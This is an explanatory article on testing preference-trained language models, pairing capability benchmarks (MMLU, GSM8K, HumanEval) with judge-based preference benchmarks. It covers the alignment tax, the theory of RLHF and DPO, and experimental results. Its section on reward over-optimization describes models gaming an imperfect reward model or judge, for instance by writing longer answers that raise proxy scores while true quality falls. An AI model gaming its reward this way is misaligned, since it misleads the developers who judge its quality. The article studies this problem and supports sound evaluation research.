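# Evaluating aligned language models with capability, preference and human tests

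## What the two kinds of test measure and why they are paired

Alignment here means further training that brings a language model's answers closer to what people want; it does not imply that the model is safe in every sense. Developers commonly test an aligned model with two kinds of benchmark. Capability benchmarks, which are questions with known answers or programming tasks with tests, show whether the model can still do what it could do before. Preference benchmarks are open-ended requests for which another language model, the judge model, rates the answers or picks the better of two. The usual rule is that capability scores should not fall and preference scores should rise. People judged answers before judge models did and still do so at greater cost, so human evaluation is used both as a test in its own right and as the standard for checking the judge models.

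### From base model to aligned model

Developers start by training a base model solely to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows what later training adds by comparing how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies George W. Bush's name, then runs on through the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops. Both responses contain the correct name, but only the second is a usable reply for someone who wanted to know who was president.

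The training between those two states is called post-training. It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects example answers and trains the model to reproduce them one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Preference training follows. People, or a model in their place, compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these comparisons to fit a reward model, a network that predicts how much people will like an answer, and then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both methods use judgments of whole answers and, unlike SFT, include examples of what to avoid. According to Lambert,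 SFT teaches format and the basic ability to follow instructions, while preference training mostly changes style and brings a smaller gain in capability.

Many developers now add a further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers to mathematics or coding problems and rewards the correct ones. Because this stage is meant to raise capability, a developer who compared the base model with the finished product could miss a loss from preference training, since gains from another stage would hide it. The paired test therefore compares two checkpoints (saved copies of the model), the reference model from just before preference training and the aligned model from just after it.

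Another drawback of comparing a post-trained model with its base model is that the two may be prompted differently, so that a gap between their scores reflects the prompt as well as the training. Lambert explains in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* that base models cannot handle a question without examples, so testers first show them several worked ones, five for the knowledge test MMLU and eight for the arithmetic test GSM8K. By early 2025, testers were giving post-trained models questions with no examples.

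The reference model is usually the SFT model. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Meta and Alibaba had already post-trained. Its results therefore show the effect of one more round of preference training on models already trained as assistants.

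### Three tests with an answer key

*Measuring massive multitask language understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MMLU. Its test set has 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. An invented example is "Which organ releases insulin into the blood?", with the options (A) the liver, (B) the pancreas, (C) the kidney and (D) the spleen. The correct answer is B.

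Testers can mark a multiple-choice item in two ways. They can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each letter and count the item as correct if the right letter has the highest. This gives practically the same result each time because it involves no random sampling. Or they can let the model write a reply and search it for the letter. The first method is more common for base models. The second is standard after post-training because it resembles real use, but a correct answer in an unexpected format can count as wrong. Lambert remarks that one typical item, about American income per head in 1850, is closer to internet trivia than to a test of intelligence, but that such items tracked the knowledge from pretraining well. That makes them useful here, because this is the knowledge developers fear losing.

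Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) published GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school math word problems, with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They reserved 1,319 of the problems for testing. Each problem takes a few steps of arithmetic. For example, if a school buys 6 boxes of 24 pencils and gives 5 pencils to each of 27 pupils, how many are left? The model writes out its working, but the tester compares only the final number with the correct answer, which is 9 here.

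*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks. In each task, the model receives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and writes the rest. To take an invented example, the function `count_long(text, n)` might have to return the number of words in `text` with more than `n` letters. The tester runs the model's code on prepared cases, such as "a quiet garden" with `n` set to 4, where the correct result is 2. A solution passes only if it gets every case right.

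Because a model may write a different solution each time, coding scores usually take the form pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled solutions passes. Generating exactly k solutions and noting whether any passed gives a very noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues generated a larger number n, counted the c solutions that passed, and averaged this quantity over all tasks:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

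Pass@k is 1 minus the chance that k solutions drawn from the n generated are all failures. With 10 solutions of which 3 pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Putting the 30% success rate into 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ instead gives 0.83, and this shortcut is too low on average. A higher temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, can lower pass@1 while raising pass@100, so a before-and-after comparison needs the same sampling settings on both sides.

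### Three tests with a judge

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, used all three of the usual preference benchmarks and give their contents.

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions from five datasets. For each instruction, a judge model compares the tested model's answer with that of a fixed opponent. The score is a win rate, the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. Version 2 adds a win rate corrected for answer length.

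MT-Bench has 80 dialogues with 160 questions in total, across eight categories that include writing, roleplay, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The judge model grades each reply from 1 to 10, and the score is the average grade.

Arena-Hard consists of 500 difficult, mostly technical queries from 250 topic clusters on Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. Its score is also a win rate against a fixed baseline model.

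Most of this material has no answer key, but the two kinds of test overlap. MT-Bench includes mathematics and coding questions, and a judge that marks down a wrong answer to one of these is measuring capability. Scores also depend on the judge and the opponent. Yang and colleagues used versions of GPT-4o as the judge throughout and as the opponent on AlpacaEval, which departs from the benchmarks' original settings. For Arena-Hard, they name one opponent in the main text and an older one in the appendix. Their scores support comparisons between models within the paper, but hardly any with scores from elsewhere.

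### Why a developer needs both scores

Preference training is meant to change how a model answers. If the judge likes the new answers no better than the old ones, the training has failed, however good the other scores are. A model does not have to forget what the pancreas does or how to write a loop in order to answer the way people prefer, so a fall on MMLU or HumanEval is a loss the developer did not intend. The rule therefore requires preference scores to rise, but only requires that any fall in capability scores stay within a limit set in advance.

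A model can easily pass either test alone for a bad reason. An exact copy of the reference model loses nothing on any capability benchmark, though its replies are no better. A model that has learned to write long, confident, neatly formatted replies may please a judge while making more arithmetic mistakes.

| | Preference score rose | Preference score did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability held** | The training probably worked. Remaining suspicion: the judge is rewarding length or layout. | The training was too weak, the comparisons taught the model nothing new, or the benchmark is too coarse to register the change. |
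| **Capability fell** | The model paid for better-liked answers with knowledge or skill, or its new style defeats the program that extracts its answers. | Something went wrong in the run, such as corrupted data, a badly chosen learning rate or a wrong prompt format. |

Kim and colleagues put the pair into symbols. Let C be a model's average score on a set of capability benchmarks, in their case MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, the science test ARC-Challenge and IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions that a program can verify. Let A be its alignment quality. The capability loss F and the alignment gain R are then

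$$F = C(\text{reference}) - C(\text{aligned}), \qquad R = A(\text{aligned}) - A(\text{reference}).$$

A is the share of human comparisons, held back from training, in which the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer than to the rejected one. Measuring it requires no judge, takes little compute and gives an exact result, but it uses existing answers and so does not test what the model itself would write.

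Their stated goal is to make R − F as large as possible, which treats one point of preference accuracy as worth one point of capability. This equal weighting is a convenience, and it can determine whether a model counts as an improvement. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a full set of comparisons about harmlessness, preference accuracy rose from 45.25% to 53.92% while average capability fell from 76.86 to 71.44. By the formula, that is a net gain of 3.25 points. A developer who had agreed to accept a capability fall of at most one point would reject the same model. The paired rule is stricter here, and I think that is right for a general-purpose assistant, because a net gain doesn't help users who need the lost skill.

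Yang and colleagues report a result that seems to fit the top left cell of the table. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B SFT model with several preference methods, including online DPO, in which the model writes new answers during training and a reward model ranks them. Online DPO raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate from 10.02% to 43.75%. MMLU barely changed (64.81 to 64.93), GSM8K rose from 72.71 to 76.50, and the average over six capability tests rose slightly. But IFEval, the one of the six that tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, fell from 70.98 to 63.40. A developer who had checked only knowledge and arithmetic would have missed this substantial loss.

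Preference tests can also disagree with each other. With Qwen2.5-7B, online DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.03% to 48.25%, while the MT-Bench grade fell from 7.71 to 7.51. MT-Bench has 80 dialogues, so a difference of 0.2 may be noise, but it does not confirm the large gain on AlpacaEval.

The rule also depends on the test measuring what the training was meant to change. A developer who trains a model to decline dangerous requests has little reason to expect a higher AlpacaEval score, since most AlpacaEval instructions are harmless. A flat score then doesn't indicate that the training failed, and the developer needs a preference test about refusals.

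### The origin of "alignment tax"

Capability lost through alignment is usually called the alignment tax. According to Wiktionary's *alignment tax*, the earliest recorded use of the phrase is in *Current work in AI alignment*, an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The term originally had a broader meaning, and the EA Forum still defines it as the additional cost of making an AI system aligned, relative to an unaligned one. That cost can include lost capability, but also added development time, the subject of a 2017 piece by Yudkowsky that the Forum lists among its sources.

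Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, measured this idea as a difference between benchmark scores. Without any preference training, they placed a prompt of about 4,600 words, containing 14 invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, before each task. They ran the coding test HumanEval with and without the prompt on models of different sizes. With the prompt, the smaller models wrote worse code, but the two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), wrote better code. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size, though changes to the test's formatting affected scores much more. Askell and colleagues cautioned that heavier interventions might still reduce performance. Preference training is one such intervention,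 because it changes the model itself.

They also collected about 6,000 head-to-head comparisons from paid workers, so they had both halves of the paired check, but the two halves made different comparisons. The coding test compared prompted models with unprompted ones, while the workers never saw an unprompted model because it would have been very unlikely to keep to the format of a dialogue. An SFT model already replies in that format, which is a practical reason to use one as the reference.

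Three months later, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), called RLHF a "low-tax alignment technique" and said the tax matters because developers might not adopt a technique with a high one.

### How the six benchmarks have aged

Lambert divides the evaluation of post-trained models into periods, each with tests that reflect what developers were then trying to train. In the chat period, which his lecture dates to 2022–23, they wanted models to converse pleasantly and usefully, and the tests for this were AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. In 2023–24 they found that post-training could improve many skills besides chat. Test suites of that time, such as the one for Tülu 3, included MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval alongside tests of factual accuracy, instruction following and safety. From 2024 developers turned to hard reasoning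 and tool use, and the lecture adds a current period of agents, which carry out long professional tasks by themselves.

This history weakens one premise of the paired rule, that capability only needs to hold steady. That standard suits a training step that concerns style. When developers also expect post-training to improve mathematics and code, an unchanged GSM8K score is the least they will accept, and for some runs it is disappointing.

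The six benchmarks are now mostly of historical interest for frontier models. As scores approach the ceiling, the only items models still get wrong are the hardest and the mislabelled ones, and Lambert puts the practical ceiling of most tests at 90 to 95%. Even newer benchmarks don't separate the leading systems well. When Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex appeared in the same week of February 2026, their headline scores differed only slightly, and people learned which suited them by using both.

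Saturation is less of a problem for smaller open models. The SFT model of Yang and colleagues answered about 65% of MMLU and 73% of GSM8K correctly, so its scores could still rise or fall, and Kim and colleagues still relied on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval in August 2026. Saturation also harms preference benchmarks more than capability tests. A GSM8K score of 95% can still fall, so the test can still detect some losses, although not damage to harder mathematics. But when a model already beats an old opponent in nearly every comparison, its score has almost no room to rise, and the preference benchmark can no longer show improvement.

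The replacements on the capability side are easy to name:

- **Knowledge:** GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which experts in many fields wrote.
- **Mathematics:** recent papers from the American competition AIME, and FrontierMath.
- **Code:** LiveCodeBench, SWE-bench, whose tasks are repairs to real software, and Terminal-Bench, whose tasks require work at a command line.

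Some of these tests are becoming outdated too. In *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), Epoch AI rated this widely used version of the SWE-bench coding test "Flawed". The same month, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Epoch AI had declared the hardest tier of FrontierMath saturated.

No single automatic test has clearly taken over the role of measuring preference. Arena-Hard was updated to a second version in 2025, and some research suites still include AlpacaEval. GDPval evaluates finished work. Its tasks come from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and graders from the same occupations compare the model's product with a human expert's. According to Lambert, developers at the laboratories still show people two models' answers side by side to learn what their benchmarks cannot measure.

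## Theory of how preference training can raise one score and lower the other

RLHF and DPO use the same mathematical model of how people choose between two answers and the same rule for how far those choices can change the language model. Neither includes a term for whether an answer is true, so training can raise or lower capability, depending on which answers people preferred and on the language model's starting point.

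### From comparisons to a reward

The usual model of a preference comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking by paired comparisons. It gives every answer a number, the reward r, and assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \operatorname{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities.

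In RLHF, the developer fits the reward model by choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose annotators judge only by length and pick the longer of two answers 73% of the time. The fitted model then gives the longer answer a reward 1 higher than the shorter one, whether or not it is correct.

### The objective and its solution

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, write the usual goal of RLHF as

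$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(y|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big).$$

Here x is a request from the training set D, y is an answer, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer. The first term is the average reward of the model's own answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers of the model in training. It is zero if the two models give the same probabilities, and it grows as the model in training puts more probability on answers that the reference model rarely gives. The number β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

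The penalty is meant to keep the language model's answers close to those the reward model was trained on, because the reward model is accurate only for similar answers. It also preserves some variety, since otherwise the language model could learn to give only one high-reward answer to each request.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

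Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward. With only two possible answers, this multiplies the odds between them by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in reward.

### A question with two answers

A reference model might give a correct short answer to a question with probability 0.6 and a wrong long answer with probability 0.4. If the long answer's reward is higher by 1 and β is 1, the weights become 0.6 and 0.4 × e ≈ 1.09, so the trained model is correct 0.6/1.69 ≈ 36% of the time. With a stronger penalty, β = 5, accuracy falls only to 55%. If the correct answer's reward is higher by 1 instead, accuracy rises to 80% at β = 1.

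We can also compute a preference score from the same numbers. A judge whose preferences exactly match the reward would compare the trained model's answer with one from the reference model and choose between them using the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Answer with the higher reward | β | Accuracy (60% before) | Win rate against the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and long | 1 | 36% | 56% |
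| Wrong and long | 5 | 55% | 51% |
| Correct and short | 1 | 80% | 55% |
| Correct and short | 5 | 65% | 51% |

At β = 1 the two win rates are almost equal, although accuracy falls by 24 points in one case and rises by 20 in the other. Whether accuracy rises or falls depends on how well the preference signal matches correctness, which can't be determined from the win rate alone.

For any number of possible answers, there is a simple approximation when β is large. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

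$$\text{change in accuracy} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(r, c)}{\beta},$$

where the covariance is over the reference model's own answers to the question. In the example it is −0.24 when the reward favours the wrong answer, which predicts a fall of 4.8 points at β = 5, close to the exact 4.9. A reward for politeness, if polite answers are correct no more often than curt ones, leaves accuracy roughly where it was.

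The approximation also implies that, on questions with two possible answers, training changes accuracy most where the reference model's accuracy is near 50%. With a reward gap of 1, the covariance has size p(1 − p), where p is the reference model's accuracy on that question. That is 0.24 at p = 0.6 but about 0.05 at p = 0.95. The same reward can also raise accuracy on some questions and lower it on others. If annotators like long answers, the model may do better on problems that need written working and worse on those where a plausible elaboration is wrong, so the benchmark average may barely change.

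### How DPO can lower the probability of the answer people chose

DPO pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Solving the optimum for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Z(x) is the same for both answers to a request, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which needs only the difference. What remains is a loss that the developer can minimize directly on the comparisons:

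$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

The chosen answer is y_w (the winner) and the rejected answer is y_l (the loser). Each training step pushes the probability of y_w up and the probability of y_l down, most strongly for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order.

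The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms. Suppose the chosen and rejected answers each start with a probability of 10%, and training lowers them to 5% and 1% respectively. With β = 1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.18, so the training counts as successful even though the chosen answer has become half as likely. The combined probability of all other answers has risen from 80% to 94%, and the loss does not directly constrain which of them gained.

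Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and produced it in a very small setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to indicate in one token whether it agreed. They trained three models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on one prompt at a time. In every setting they reported, the preferred token lost between 0.21 and 0.96 in probability at some point in training. The loss was often harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lower-case "yes". The result was worse when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", because "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the opposite answer, "Yes", rose.

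Razin and colleagues give a geometric explanation. The model stores a vector for each token, and a DPO step moves its output along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two tokens are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and what remains may point towards something unrelated or opposite. The same happens with full-length answers whose internal representations are close. When the researchers used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two answers were most similar prevented the fall.

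A drop in the probability of chosen answers does not prove that training has damaged the model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) pointed out that developers often run SFT on the chosen answers just before DPO. The reference model is then already fitted to those answers, so almost any movement away from it makes them less likely on average. In their experiments, win rates first rose as this probability fell and declined only later. A developer has to look at what the model writes instead of the chosen answers to tell whether the drop is harmful.

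Preference training can also penalize the correct parts of a rejected answer. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, note that standard DPO compares whole answers, so a long chain of reasoning with a single mistake is penalized in full. In a mathematics problem, training lowers the probability of the correct steps along with the wrong one, unless the chosen answer contains the same steps and raises their probability again. Length is another source of distortion. Kim and colleagues show that a large difference in length can dominate the quantity inside the DPO loss.

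### Three reasons for a lower capability score

A fall on MMLU or HumanEval can reflect three quite different changes in the model, and they call for different repairs.

**Training may have overwritten knowledge.** A language model uses the same parameters for many tasks, so an update that improves refusals may damage arithmetic. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, describe this with gradients, the directions in parameter space along which a loss rises fastest. Let g_safe be the gradient of the safety loss and g_ref that of the loss on some general skill. A small training step of size η against g_safe changes the general loss by about

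$$-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{ref}},\, g_{\text{safe}}\rangle.$$

If the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, their inner product is negative and the general loss rises. The KL penalty only partly prevents this, because it discourages large changes in the model's answers to the training requests but does not specifically target the part of an update that harms other skills.

Sun and colleagues compute gradients on small sets of general data and subtract from each safety update the component that lies along them. When they applied this to SFT followed by DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average performance gain rose from 33.98% to 42.74%. That average combines safety and general-ability tests, so it is only indirect evidence of how much knowledge ordinary training overwrites. They do not claim that interference explains the whole alignment tax, and they also list poorly calibrated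 refusals, optimizer settings and benchmark sensitivity as possible sources.

**Knowledge may remain in the model but no longer appear in the tested format.** If rewards are finite and β is above zero, the optimum of the KL objective changes the probabilities of the reference model's possible answers but never reduces any of them to zero. In the two-answer example, the model that answers correctly 36% of the time would still have about a 99% chance of giving at least one correct answer in ten tries. A change of format can also lower a score without any loss of knowledge, as Razin and colleagues' harmless shift from "Yes" to "yes" would if the scorer accepted only the exact string.

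Lambert takes a similar view of post-training in general. In what he calls the elicitation interpretation, post-training mostly amplifies useful behaviour that the base model already has. His example is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 in its second version, mainly because of new post-training. If post-training can draw out that much, a badly chosen round could plausibly hide some of it again. Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies that attribute forgetting to "representational routing failures", in which the model no longer reaches a skill it still has. None of this establishes how often hidden skills are the cause of a measured tax.

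**The model may sample from a narrower range of answers.** As β approaches zero, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-reward answer. This may lower pass@k while leaving a single-answer score unchanged or raising it. Take a coding benchmark on which the reference model solves every task with probability 0.3. Its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@10 is about 97%. Suppose that after training it writes the same program every time for a given task, and that program is right on 40% of the tasks. Its pass@1 and pass@10 are then both 40%. The change is an improvement for a product that shows the user one answer, but much worse for a system that generates ten programs and runs tests to pick one. How much variety real models lose has to be measured.

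Some checks can help separate these cases. A new prompt or a few worked examples should recover much of a score that fell because of format, but little of one that fell because the model lost knowledge. If pass@1 holds while pass@k drops, the likely cause is narrower sampling. Several causes can occur together, so if a better prompt recovers half of the lost points, that does not show what caused the loss of the other half.

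### Too much optimization against an imperfect reward

In practice, the reward is only an estimate of what people want, based on a limited number of comparisons. Training can keep raising this estimate after real quality has stopped improving, which is called reward over-optimization or reward hacking.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the experiment that defined the subject. The models are long out of date, but later papers still build on the design. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so the experimenters used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. For each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and then optimized a language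 model against a proxy in two ways. Reinforcement learning changed the model itself, while best-of-n sampling generated n answers from the unchanged model and kept the one with the highest proxy score.

Under both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score indicated more improvement than there was. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

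$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

with separately fitted constants a and b for each method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance. Under reinforcement learning, the KL penalty only made the model stop earlier on the same curve, as ending training sooner would have done. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

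For the true reward to fall, the proxy must go wrong on kinds of answers that were rare or absent in its training data. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may score longer answers higher without limit, and the language model will keep lengthening its answers after the extra text stops helping. Random error in the proxy does not explain the decline. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, selecting answers with a high proxy score still improves the true reward, but by half as much as expected.

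The gold score itself measures preference, and the experiment included no test with an answer key. The result therefore shows that too much preference training can lower even the preference score, but it provides no direct evidence about an alignment tax. It also shows why the choice of judge matters, since a judge model that shared the proxy's bias toward longer answers would keep giving higher scores after the gold score had peaked.

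The same problem occurs without a separate reward model. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. Win rates again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and runs with a weak penalty often did best after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model declined earliest. Correcting for length did not eliminate the decline.

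They also found that, among models of the same size, the trained model's accuracy in ranking chosen answers above rejected ones had little or no relation to its win rate. Kim and colleagues' alignment quality A is a similar ranking accuracy, so it too may rise without the model writing better answers.

The more recent Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, adds the amount of preference data to the theory. In their simplified model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

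$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given request. Once K passes roughly log(pM), moving further from the reference model brings no more benefit and risks over-optimization. Because of the logarithm, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats (the unit of KL divergence when it uses natural logarithms).

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, but log M accounted for 99.0%. The data rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root much more firmly than they establish the exact formula, although the results for the larger proxies do fit the predicted formula better.

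### The size of the effect in a given run

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, does limit how much accuracy can change. If the average KL divergence on a set of questions is K nats, accuracy on them can change by at most √(K/2). In the two-answer example at β = 1, with the reward on the wrong answer, K is about 0.12 and the limit is 25 points, just above the actual fall of 24. At K = 2 the limit reaches 100 points, so from there on it rules nothing out. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a nominal divergence of about 5.9 nats, well above that threshold.

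The ceiling also applies only to the questions on which the developer measured K. Developers normally track divergence on the training requests, which may be mostly chat, while the benchmark covers law or Python. The objective has no term for the benchmark questions, so the effect on them depends on how the update carries over through the model's shared parameters, which the closed-form optimum does not describe.

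A developer could estimate in advance whether preference training will raise or lower a benchmark score by sampling the reference model's answers to the benchmark questions, scoring them with the reward model, and checking whether correct answers score higher. This would detect a reward that favours wrong answers on those questions, but not knowledge that training overwrites. It also assumes that training reaches the optimum, which a real run with a limited number of steps may not do. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, and they leave human preferences and actual training to future work. The developer has to test the model before and after training to find out whether a particular run lowers its GSM8K score by half a point or by ten.

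## Training experiments on capability before and after alignment

Alignment training can leave a model's capability almost unchanged or reduce it substantially, even when the starting model is the same. In two separate studies, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by DPO with β = 0.1, and its preference scores mostly rose. Its GSM8K score fell by 0.2 points in one study and by 10.4 in the other. They used different preference comparisons and learning rates, so the contrast alone doesn't show what caused the larger loss.

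### How the loss develops during training

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper reported a significant alignment tax and an attempt to reduce it by mixing pretraining text into the preference training. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) used the same design with a small open model, OpenLLaMA-3B, and measured the tax during training. The model is long out of date, but the experiment shows how the loss developed, which a single before-and-after comparison would miss.

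The researchers began with SFT on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT, and used the resulting model as the reference. In each round of preference training that followed, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 requests, a reward model scored them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring answer to each request. The next round started from the new model. They tested capability with four sets of multiple-choice questions (which they group as common sense), two reading comprehension tests, and one test of translation from French to English.

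As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation scores kept falling, while the common-sense score rose at first and then fell. An evaluator would have reported a benefit from alignment after testing common sense at an early checkpoint, but an alignment tax after testing translation at the last one. The reward came from a reward model, so these results don't prove that people would have preferred the later checkpoints.

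Kim and colleagues found that newer models lost some capability after alignment, using tests that developers commonly choose to compare a model before and after. Their training data came from HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022. The DPO run went through all 43,835 training pairs in the dataset's helpfulness part three times.

| Score (%) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before | After | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before | After |
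|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.78 | 66.22 | 73.49 | 73.02 |
| GSM8K | 84.91 | 76.27 | 84.08 | 83.85 |
| HumanEval | 66.46 | 62.80 | 84.15 | 79.27 |
| IFEval | 80.55 | 70.68 | 76.37 | 70.38 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.62 | 81.57 | 89.51 | 89.51 |
| Preference accuracy | 61.64 | 65.40 | 62.84 | 66.17 |

Llama scored lower on all five capability tests after alignment. It solved about 114 fewer of the 1,319 GSM8K problems. It solved only six fewer of the 164 HumanEval tasks, which is much weaker evidence of a decline. Qwen's arithmetic score did not fall and it kept nearly all of its MMLU score, but it lost 6 points on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions.

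The preference accuracy in the last row is the measure A from the paired formula, so nobody judged the models' own answers. The experiment measures the loss of capability much better than the benefit to a user.

### Opposite results from similar training

In *MaPPO*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built their comparisons without human annotators. They took requests from UltraFeedback, a public collection, had the model write eight answers to each, and scored the answers with a ready-made reward model. They used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. They then ran DPO and tested the models on both kinds of benchmark.

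Llama-3-8B-Instruct mostly improved. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 10.85% to 22.48% and its Arena-Hard score from 10.2 to 22.4. GSM8K rose from 73.4 to 75.5 and IFEval from 70.4 to 77.0, while MMLU barely changed. But its score fell from 30.2 to 27.5 on GPQA, a science test, and from 53.7 to 51.5 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

The same procedure had a very different effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its judge scores rose on AlpacaEval (27.03% to 32.01%) and Arena-Hard (42.9 to 45.5) and barely changed on MT-Bench (8.61 to 8.56). MMLU, IFEval and GPQA each changed by at most half a point, but GSM8K fell from 81.7 to 71.3, or about 137 more wrong answers. A developer who tested capability only with MMLU would have accepted this model. Part of the GSM8K drop may come from a change in answer format.

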